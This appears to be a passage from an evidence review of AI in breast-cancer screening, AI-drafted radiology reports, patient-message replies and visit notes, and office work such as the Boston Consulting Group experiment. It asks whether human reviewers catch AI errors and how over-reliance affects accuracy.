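| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading, found 29% more cancers and raised almost the same number of false alarms.

The gain in detection seems to have grown during the trial. It was about 20% among the first 80,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got used to the AI and came to trust it more as they learned what had happened to the women they recalled. That would be an example of outcome feedback, though the increase could also be due to chance.

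### What "non-inferior" means

The main purpose of MASAI was to test whether AI-supported screening was non-inferior to double reading, meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance. Trials use such a margin because they cannot prove that two rates are exactly equal. The MASAI team set it at 20% of the interval cancer rate with double reading, or 0.35 more interval cancers per 1,000 women screened.

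The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported screening passed because the upper limit of 1.18 is below 1.20, which rules out a 20% rise. The data are still compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

The trial therefore doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% as an effect of the AI. Stephen Duffy, an emeritus professor of cancer screening in London, told the news agency AFP that AI-supported screening was as safe as reading by two radiologists, but that a reduction in later cancers still needed confirmation (quoted in Știrile ProTV's *Studiu*).

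### Where the higher sensitivity came from

The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant, but it needs some unpacking. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, so the calculation is:

- with AI, 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%
- without AI, 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared afterwards. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had 420 and the other group had 355. Some of the 65 extra cancers may be due to chance. Others would probably have been found at the next screening, so the AI brought their diagnosis forward by up to two years. Some might never have caused any trouble. Finding such cancers is called overdiagnosis, which harms women through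 needless treatment and makes sensitivity look better.

The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. There was no increase in low-grade *in situ* cancers, which are abnormal cells that have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are a common source of overdiagnosis. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. The next screening round should help to show whether the AI mostly brought diagnoses forward. If it did, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the women who had AI-supported screening.

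### What MASAI can't separate

MASAI compared an arrangement in which most women had one reader, who could see an AI risk score and sometimes marks, with one in which women had two readers and no AI. The results show that the AI arrangement worked at least as well, but not which part was responsible. The marks could even have made individual radiologists worse, if the scores and the extra reader for high-risk examinations more than made up for it. To isolate the effect of the marks, a trial would have to keep the scores and the number of readers the same and randomise only the marks.

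The MASAI team is working on part of this problem by running the same software on the mammograms from the double-reading group, trial leader Kristina Lång says in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The team can then check whether radiologists who saw a low score raised fewer false alarms than radiologists who read similar mammograms without a score. This comparison still won't separate the effect of the score from the effect of having one fewer reader.

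### PRAIM

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a different arrangement in Germany, known as PRAIM. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, with the AI assisting them. The AI tagged 57% of examinations as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, a "safety net" alert appeared only if the radiologist read the images and cleared the woman. The alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

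| Safety net, among 260,739 women in the AI group | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A radiologist cleared it and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The woman was recalled | 541 |
| She had cancer | 204 |

About one in eleven alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, a far higher rate than CAD's one cancer per 2,000 marks. Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts. Nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer, so it is unclear whether the rejections were good judgement or under-reliance.

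In PRAIM, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalls were slightly lower with AI. But the study was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and some habitually read the "normal" ones with it and then switched to their usual software for the rest. This left more of the suspicious mammograms in the group without AI. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to comparable examinations. Before the correction, the rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, so it increased the difference from 0.4 to 1.0 cancers per 1,000 women.

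The extra cancers found in PRAIM also raise more concern about overdiagnosis than those in MASAI, because about 0.6 of the additional 1.0 per 1,000 were *in situ*. Data on interval cancers in PRAIM were not yet available.

### General radiologists in the United States

In a third large study, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, McCabe and colleagues studied 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists who started using AI from DeepHealth, McCabe's employer. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* that the general radiologists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations, about the same as specialists with AI (4.76). The specialists' detection rate did not change significantly. The general radiologists' recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.4%, which is about ten more false alarms for each additional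 cancer, compared with the 156 that Fenton and colleagues had estimated for CAD.

The software showed marks to a radiologist. Axente (2026), in *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients*, explains that it also sent a mammogram to an expert for another look if the AI found it suspicious but the radiologist did not recall the woman. Some of the improvement among "general radiologists" may therefore come from the expert's review.

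*Multistage AI-driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance* compared mammograms from September 2021 to May 2022, before the AI workflow was introduced, with mammograms from August to December 2022, after it was introduced. Other changes between those periods could have affected the results, although the researchers adjusted for differences in the patients and in the radiologists' experience. The earlier readings had also used older CAD software, so the study compares new software with old rather than with unaided reading.

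| | How women came to have AI | Cancers found per 1,000, without and with AI | Recalls per 1,000, without and with AI | Interval cancers known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Random assignment | 5.0 and 6.4 | 19 and 21 | Yes |
| PRAIM | Radiologists' choice | 5.7 and 6.7 | 38 and 37 | Not yet |
| US general radiologists | Date of screening | 3.8 and 5.0 | 91 and 104 | No |

All three studies found a gain in detection, so it is unlikely to be a chance result in one programme. But only in MASAI can the gain be attributed to the AI arrangement with much confidence, and it is also the only study that shows what happened to the women whom radiologists cleared. MASAI used one AI product and one make of mammography machine in one part of Sweden, where radiologists recall very few women, so its results may differ in a country that recalls one in ten.

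### How the reader studies can also be right

These results seem to conflict with the Nottingham study, in which the typical reader's sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on cancers that the AI missed. Much of the difference arises because a screening programme counts all cancers, not just the ones that the AI missed. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, however, compares the Nottingham finding with the study of general radiologists and attributes their different results to the person reading.

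PRAIM's figures allow a rough comparison with Nottingham's. Among examinations that the AI had tagged as normal, radiologists with AI support found 20 cancers in 154,891 women, or 0.13 per 1,000. Radiologists without it found 25 in 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000. So the detection rate for cancers that the AI had wrongly tagged as normal was about 45% lower with AI support, the same relative drop as Nottingham's fall from 71% to 39%.

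The close match is partly luck, because 20 and 25 are small numbers. The comparison could also be distorted because radiologists could choose which software to use. For instance, a radiologist who noticed something odd on a mammogram tagged "normal" might have switched to the other software to examine it. But the AI rarely tags a cancer as normal, so even if the loss is real, it is only 0.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against an estimated overall gain of 1.0.

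The timing of the AI's suggestions may have helped too. In PRAIM the alert came after the radiologist's own decision, and in MASAI the marks were supposed to appear at the end of the reading.

### Should anyone read the low-risk mammograms?

If AI is so rarely wrong about normal mammograms, it may seem unnecessary for people to read them. In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, the head of NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the US, said it could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if regulators allowed it. Tech Newsday's *NYC hospital chief says AI could take over some radiology work* (2026) reports that he proposed having AI read mammograms and X-rays first, so that radiologists would see only those that looked abnormal. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) quotes him as saying AI is now "better than human beings" at spotting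 breast cancers.

Evidence supports the claim that AI preserves accuracy when it is compared with one radiologist. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software on 115,973 past mammograms from England's National Health Service. The AI identified 54.1% of the women who had cancer, while the first human reader identified 43.7%. Both figures are low because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared long after the screening. The AI's specificity was slightly lower than the reader's, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%.

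PRAIM provides the strongest argument for leaving some mammograms unread. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the AI had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. In terms of the break-even condition, the radiologists corrected 20 of the AI's errors and overturned 1,885 of its correct answers. That is about 94 false alarms per cancer found, compared with about 6 across the whole AI group. These recalls could still be worthwhile, since a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, detection would have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6% higher, recalls would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have had 57% fewer examinations to read.

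This calculation may undervalue the readers, however. The radiologists knew that the AI had tagged these examinations as normal, and spent a median of 16 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds on examinations without a tag or an alert. Radiologists without AI support found one cancer per 4,300 women when reading "normal" examinations, compared with one per 7,700 in the group with AI support. If radiologists defer to the AI, their reading adds less, so removing them looks more reasonable than it would if they had searched properly.

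The newest prospective test is the AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, which *Nature Medicine* published in March 2026. The AI cleared low-risk examinations without any human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. According to the Institut national du cancer, all 31,301 women also had standard double reading in parallel, so none of them depended on the AI alone. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AI strategy removed about two-thirds of examinations from human reading and raised cancer detection by 15%. Recalls also rose by nearly 15%, presumably from the examinations that radiologists read with AI support.

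*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports a similar result from a study of past examinations in Norway, where AI triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

Katz's remarks met with strong opposition. The Doctors Council (2026), a union that represents physicians in his hospitals, called on the management to "value healers over algorithms" and said that technology should strengthen physicians' judgement, not replace it. According to *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now*, radiologists called the idea "dangerous" and "naive". Jean-Philippe Masson, who heads the French federation of radiologists, told AFP that a radiologist cannot sign a report just because the AI found nothing. His example was an AI that mistakes crossing blood vessels for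 a cancer, but a radiologist would still review such a false alarm under Katz's proposal. The proposal's weakness is that no radiologist would review a scan in which the AI had missed a cancer.

Software can behave differently in a new clinic. When researchers installed Google's system at 12 NHS sites, without letting it affect patients' care, the scores had shifted and they had to reset the threshold. If a person reads every mammogram, such a shift may waste time or cause extra recalls. If nobody reads the low-risk ones, cancers could go unread, and the hospital might not find out for a year or two unless it monitors the system closely.

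AI can also save work without leaving any mammogram unread. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports on GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women in one region of the UK. When the AI recommended a recall and the two human readers did not, another person reviewed the case, and these reviews found 11 more cancers. The researchers estimated by simulation that their main AI workflow could find 10% more cancers with up to 31% less work.

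MASAI doesn't settle the argument, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. In the US, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, Katz's proposal would leave many mammograms with no human reader. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a much larger British trial, with 700,000 women at 30 sites, which is testing whether AI can replace the second reader but also keeps a human first reader.

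## Do clinicians catch the errors in reports, messages and notes that AI drafts?

A sentence in an AI draft stays in the patient's record unless someone removes it, even if the clinician paid it no attention, whereas an ignored mark on a scan never reaches the record. To catch false statements, a thorough reviewer has to check each sentence against the scan, the patient's message or the consultation. To notice what is missing, they have to start from the scan or the message and read it as if they were going to write the document themselves. This second check takes up much of the time that the draft should save, so a busy clinician is more likely to skip it.

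What an AI has missed is easier to notice in some documents than in others. Radiology reports usually go through the organs in a fixed order and state what is normal. If the AI overlooks fluid around the lungs, its draft will probably contain the false sentence "no pleural effusion", which the radiologist can compare with the image. A reply to a patient has no such list, so nothing in the draft shows that a warning is missing. A doctor checking a consultation note has only their memory of the conversation to compare it with, unless they go back to a recording.

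### Radiology reports in ordinary practice

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied a model that drafts reports on all kinds of plain X-ray at Northwestern Medicine, a system of 12 hospitals. The model produced a draft within seconds, and radiologists could select it as a template in their usual software and edit it. The study compared 11,980 X-rays reported using these drafts to 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they started using them. The average time per report was 189 seconds without the drafts and 160 seconds with them.

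The radiologists changed, added or removed words equal to 31% of the draft's length for a typical chest X-ray, and 63% for other X-rays.

Radiologists rated 800 reports on a four-point scale, half written from AI drafts and half without, not knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy. The researchers also measured accuracy by counting addenda, which are corrections to a report that a radiologist has already signed. There were 17 with the drafts and 16 without.

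The addenda are weak evidence, because someone has to notice an error before correcting it. The blinded review is much better evidence, but 400 reports per group is a small sample for comparing rates of rare errors. If 12 reports in 400 had a serious error without drafts and 20 in 400 had one with them, chance could easily explain the difference. Yet a real increase of that size would affect about 6,000 of the 299,000 X-rays from which the researchers drew their samples. The study was also not randomised, so radiologists may have chosen to use drafts for the X-rays that suited them.

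Stable accuracy also doesn't show that the radiologists were good at catching errors. If the drafts rarely contained a serious error, even careless checking would have left the final reports about as accurate as before. Another part of the study gives some idea of what the drafts missed. Among 97,651 X-rays, the radiologists' reports identified 33 urgent and unexpected cases of pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse). A system that searched the AI drafts for this finding flagged 24 of them. The radiologists had described eight of the other nine as small, suspected or uncertain. This count excludes any pneumothorax that both the draft and the radiologist overlooked. But the drafts could also have prevented human errors. One patient went home from the emergency department after a first reading missed a large pneumothorax that the system had flagged, and the hospital called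 the patient back six hours later.

*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a stronger comparison, in which pairs of junior radiologists reported the same image, one with an AI draft and one without, before a senior colleague finalised the report. Reports that started from a draft scored slightly higher for quality (4.36 against 4.12) and for agreement with expert judgement (4.30 against 4.14). The help from good drafts seems to have outweighed any harm from bad ones for inexperienced radiologists.

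### Planted errors and missing findings

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) ran a small pilot with three readers, two of them still in training, and 20 chest CT scans. They had GPT-4 write simulated drafts from the original reports and insert one to three errors in half of the drafts. The readers also reported scans using a standard template that described every organ as normal.

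The median time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the drafts. An experienced radiologist counted clinically significant errors in the final reports and found an average of 0.27 per report with the drafts (about 8 errors in 30 reports) and 0.38 with the template (about 11 in 29). If about half of the 30 drafts contained at least one planted error, the readers probably removed many of them, although some may have been too minor to count as clinically significant.

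The result is encouraging, but the study was far too small to settle whether readers stay vigilant. The drafts without planted errors were also unusually good, because they came from radiologists' own reports. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether right or wrong, which helps readers check false alarms but doesn't draw their attention to a sentence that wrongly calls something normal.

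Radiologists in a Singapore study removed AI findings far more often than they added their own. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists report 1,054 chest X-rays without AI and then, after a four-week break, with it. The software listed its findings as tags, and the radiologist accepted or rejected each one to build the report. The radiologists removed at least one of the AI's findings in 46.7% of cases and added a finding it had not flagged in 3.1%.

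The software may have flagged too much and missed little, or the radiologists may have checked the listed findings without looking for others. The median time to report an X-ray that the AI had classed as normal fell from two minutes to 12 seconds, which left little time to look for missed findings. The study measured speed, not accuracy, so it can't show which explanation is right. The radiologists had already reported the same X-rays unaided, so comparing the two sets of reports could show whether they left out any findings when using the AI.

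### What a rising acceptance rate means

Hospitals can easily measure how often clinicians approve a draft without changing it. In an experiment by Hong and colleagues, five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays with AI drafts (Radiology Business, *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*). The share of drafts they approved unedited rose from 54.6% to 60.2% over the experiment, and their reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds.

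The rise could be good or bad news. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 drafts contain a real error, and that reviewers approve 50 of these unedited. They also approve 496 of the 800 sound drafts and reword the rest to suit their own style. Their acceptance rate is then 54.6%. With these invented figures, any one of three changes would raise it to 60.2%:

| What changes | Faulty drafts | Faulty drafts approved unedited | Sound drafts approved unedited |
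|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 200 | 50 | 496 |
| The drafts improve | 50 | 13 | 589 |
| Reviewers reword less | 200 | 50 | 552 |
| Reviewers check less | 200 | 106 | 496 |

The acceptance rate is the same, but the number of faulty drafts that get through falls by three-quarters in one case and more than doubles in another.

The radiologists in Hong's study all used one model, so better drafts are an unlikely explanation. Less rewording and less checking would both have saved time. The radiologists approved 68.9% of the drafts for normal X-rays but only 52.6% for abnormal ones, a reassuring sign that they were not approving everything by reflex. Hong and colleagues write that the radiologists' growing comfort did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports, and they want studies in real clinics to test whether it does.

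A low acceptance rate is equally hard to interpret, because clinicians don't accept all of one another's work either. The systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* cites a large study of chest X-ray reports in which readers accepted 70.5% of the AI's reports and 73.3% of the radiologists'. Both kinds of report left out findings at similar rates (18.5% for the AI's and 17.8% for the radiologists'). An acceptance rate close to 100% would therefore be a reason to suspect that reviewers had stopped checking.

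### Four faulty replies to patients

Patients in many health systems can write to their doctors through an online portal, and more than 100 systems already use AI to help with the replies, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI drafts to edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained errors:

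- a mistake in the name of a medicine
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition that the symptoms could mean a blood clot and were urgent
- advice about a stomach virus for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty AI drafts on average. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four faulty drafts. Even so, 90% said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

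If at least 65% of physicians missed each error and the average miss rate was about two-thirds, physicians must have missed the two omitted warnings about as often as the two false statements. Four errors are too few to show whether this holds for omissions and false statements in general.

Medical Economics also reports that between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without any edits. That is at most nine people, so at least four of those who missed each error had edited the draft. They may have only added a greeting or tidied a sentence, so a hospital could not rely on edits as proof of careful review.

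No physicians in the experiment wrote replies without AI drafts, so it can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis anyway. The patients were also fictitious, which may have made the physicians less careful. Errors do no harm when the clinician discards the draft, and in a real pilot by Afshar and colleagues, clinicians used only 2.6% of the AI's drafts with little or no editing (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*).

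Clinicians who keep a draft may adopt its judgement of what matters as well as its wording. Hu and colleagues also describe an early experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), in which six radiation oncologists answered 100 invented messages from cancer patients. GPT-4's drafts offered more education and less direct action than the doctors' own replies, and about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. When the doctors worked from the drafts, their replies became longer and more alike, as one would expect if they were keeping much of the AI's content.

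### Drafts in real inboxes

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital for 16 weeks. For each reply, clinicians could start from the AI's draft or from a blank page. They started from the draft in 529 of 919 replies (58%), but only 227, about a quarter of all replies, kept more than about a tenth of the draft's text.

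| Median time in seconds | Before starting the reply | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Draft, more than 10% kept | 53 | 74 | 153 |
| Draft, less than 10% kept | 54 | 100 | 171 |

Clinicians who kept more of the draft wrote faster but spent longer reading first, so they saved almost no time. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues expect clinicians to get faster with practice. But some of the extra reading time presumably goes into checking the draft, so if they do get faster, it could be because they have become more skilled or because they have begun to skim.

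The researchers take their results as a sign of safe use, but they did not measure errors in the replies that patients received. They measured how many words the draft and the reply had in common, which shows little about whether the meaning changed. By this measure, changing one word of medical advice is a smaller edit than adding "Get well soon!" In one of their examples, the AI advised a patient to wait three weeks after a norovirus infection before sending a stool sample, and the doctor changed this to four.

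Clinicians at a large health system in New York used 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patient messages, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to review. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved clinicians at NYU about 20 seconds per reply, though reviewing them could cancel out the saving. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found across 35 studies of AI-drafted replies that clinicians used few drafts in practice, nearly always had to edit them and did not consistently save time.

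### How much would a clinician have to change?

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much clinicians would edit AI-drafted replies to patients, without having anyone edit them. They collected 146,000 patient messages with the replies clinicians at a rural American health system had written. They used most of these to train models, then compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies to 700 test messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes this as a study of a portal that uses AI to draft replies, but the health system did not use these models for live messages.

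Software compared each draft with the clinician's reply sentence by sentence, checking whether the points in one also appeared in the other. Anything missing from the draft counted as text the clinician would have to add, and anything extra as text to delete. The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, covered 43% of what the clinicians had written, but only 20% of its own text matched theirs. Its combined score was 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 26% reduction in editing. This interpretation assumes that deleting a sentence takes as much work as adding one, and it leaves out the time spent reading the draft. In the Dutch hospital, reading time cancelled out most of the saving.

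Clinicians disagree a good deal about what to tell a patient, so much of the editing would reflect their preferences, and a low score does not mean that the drafts were wrong. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the score was 0.24, about the same as for the best AI.

The content of the drafts is more revealing. These figures compare the clinicians with three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers, before any adaptation to the task:

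| Share of replies that contain | Clinicians | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A question about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| A question about medication | 30% | 5% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| A treatment plan | 19% | 82% |

The models tended to give an answer when a clinician would first have asked for more information. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI's reply suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Nothing in the AI's reply was obviously false, so a reviewer who checked only its statements could have sent it. Training the models on the kinds of content that clinicians include led to many more questions in their replies.

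### Notes of consultations

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the visit note. The doctor is better placed to review this draft than an AI-drafted report or message, because they took part in the conversation and usually reached their own view before the AI wrote anything. But they may sign the note hours and many patients later, when a missing detail is hard to remember.

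*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* reports a randomised trial at UCLA Health in which 238 physicians in 14 specialties used one of two scribes, DAX or Nabla, or wrote notes as usual. According to 24x7, the average time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, and by 18 seconds in a comparison group, a net saving of about 23 seconds. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports that both scribes improved physicians' well-being and that DAX also made their work feel less demanding.

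UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes a second randomised trial, at the University of Wisconsin, which found less burnout and less time spent on notes. Consultant360 adds that the software's performance did not drift during the trial and concludes that the notes remained accurate. But steady performance alone does not make notes accurate, because software can make the same errors every month and physicians can keep missing them.

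A larger study in 2026, which compared clinicians at several sites without randomising them, also found modest savings. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports that clinicians using AI scribes spent 13 fewer minutes on electronic records for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, and saw about one more patient every two weeks. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a pooled analysis of 23 studies that found a moderate reduction in the work of writing notes, but the studies were generally of low quality.

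*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* tested six products and found that each left something out at least once. Scribes also make false statements, some of which are easy to spot. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists describe how a scribe working in Dutch turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, or "plant care". Another of its errors was more dangerous because it sounded like something a doctor would say. After a patient talked about their cancer during a cardiology visit, the draft advised them to continue chemotherapy.

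*Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* argues that AI errors may be harder to see than human ones because they look like the rest of the note. It adds that notes written without AI have errors too, since doctors often copy old notes forward and repeat the mistakes in them. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a comparison of 710 emergency visits in which notes from an AI scribe were about as good as notes from human scribes for adults, but worse for children. It also cites a study in which AI made notes shorter, which could mean less padding or missing information.

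In a British survey, *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of the family doctors who used AI scribes said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. About half the users considered the errors insignificant or minor. But doctors can only report the errors they notice, so a doctor who rarely finds one may have an accurate scribe or may not be reading closely.

John Mafi, the senior researcher on the UCLA trial, said in a news release quoted by HealthDay that scribes "occasionally generate clinically significant inaccuracies" and that physicians must stay vigilant. His comment is about the scribes' drafts, and researchers would have to compare signed notes with recordings of the visits to learn how many inaccuracies remain after review.

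### Which studies examined the finished document?

| Study | Main outcomes |
|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Accuracy of final reports, time |
| Acosta and colleagues | Errors in final reports, time |
| Biro and colleagues | Planted errors left in replies, opinions of the drafts |
| Hong and colleagues | Acceptance of drafts, quality ratings, time |
| Sridharan and colleagues | Time, agreement with the AI |
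| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | Use of drafts, amount of editing, time |
| Seegmiller and colleagues | Estimated editing, with no finished document |
| UCLA and Wisconsin trials | Time, well-being or exhaustion |

Only the studies in the first three rows directly assessed errors in what clinicians signed or sent, and only two of those planted errors to see what reviewers would miss. Their results differ widely, but so do the tasks. Radiologists had the image and a report that covered each organ, whereas the physicians answering messages had to think of a danger that the draft never mentioned.

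Researchers could study real replies in the same way. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes 146,681 patient messages from Stanford, each with the AI's draft and the clinician's final reply. Comparing the two shows what the clinician changed. To find out what the clinician should have changed, researchers would also have to check the reply against the patient's message and medical record.

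## What happens to accuracy and opinion when AI drafts office work?

Most office documents have no test like the biopsy that can show whether a radiologist was right. A strategy memo can be persuasive but wrong, and a paragraph can get every fact right while misrepresenting what its author thinks. Researchers studying office drafting have therefore set tasks with a known answer, planted errors in AI suggestions, or asked strangers what a text conveys.

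### Consultants and the task GPT-4 got wrong

The best-known experiment, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), gave realistic assignments to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write instructions for it. The paper first circulated in September 2023 and appeared in a journal in March 2026.

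About half of the consultants did 18 tasks that suited the AI, starting with ideas for a new shoe for a neglected market. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their answers about 32% higher. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that consultants who scored in the lower half on an earlier test improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%.

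The gain was smaller when design students with footwear experience graded only the creativity of the shoe ideas. On that measure, consultants with GPT-4 scored 12% to 14% higher than those without it.

The other consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but the notes contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the material.

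| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the argument (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Averaged over the two AI groups, accuracy was 19 percentage points lower than without AI. Most consultants with GPT-4 still gave the right answer, which means many must have corrected or ignored its mistake, but more would have been right without GPT-4.

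The last row shows marks from graders who didn't know the right answer and judged only how clear and persuasive the reasoning was. They gave higher marks to consultants with AI, even among those whose recommendation was wrong. A manager who reads the memo but not the interview notes would therefore find the bad advice more convincing than if a consultant had written it without AI.

The overview of how to use GPT-4 did not protect the consultants from error and may have made them less accurate, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The experiment also does not show how often consultants meet such tasks, because the researchers chose this one expecting the AI to fail at it.

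### Newer tools and live customers

AI can improve the overall quality of legal work even as the people submitting it miss more false statements. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes a 2025 experiment in which o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and Vincent AI, a tool that looks up legal sources, both improved overall quality on most tasks. Earlier research with GPT-4 had found smaller gains. Schwarcz and colleagues, who ran the newer experiment with law students, found that invented material in the finished work increased somewhat with o1-preview, but with Vincent AI stayed at about the same level as in the work of students who had no AI.

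*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that a task's ambiguity predicts problems better than its complexity does. Gains from AI were most consistent on structured tasks, while results on ambiguous ones depended on users' skill and strategy. The review also describes users who simply pasted in the AI's response. This saves time and doesn't harm quality if the response is good, but nobody has checked whether it is.

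Customer service offers a rare outside check on the quality of work, because customers tend to come back if their problem isn't solved. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, in which an AI assistant shortened chats and raised customers' ratings but did not reduce the number of customers who had to try again. The weakest agents gained most, while the best agents got lower ratings and resolved fewer problems with the assistant. The best agents may have relied on it too much, replacing their own good answers with its average ones, or it may just have distracted them.

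A company that looked only at chat length and ratings would have called the assistant a success.

### When do office workers say they check?

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 times they had used generative AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own ability reported more. The workers said they checked the AI's answers to improve their work or avoid harmful mistakes. When they didn't check, common reasons were that they lacked time, thought the task was trivial, or didn't know enough about the subject to improve the answer.

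*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) highlights another of the survey's findings, that workers described moving from "doing" a task to "overseeing" it.

The survey is good evidence of how people see their own checking and why they skip it. Like the family doctors' reports of errors in AI notes, it can't show how many errors people miss. It also doesn't establish that confidence in AI causes people to check less, because they may trust the AI more on easy tasks, which also need less checking.

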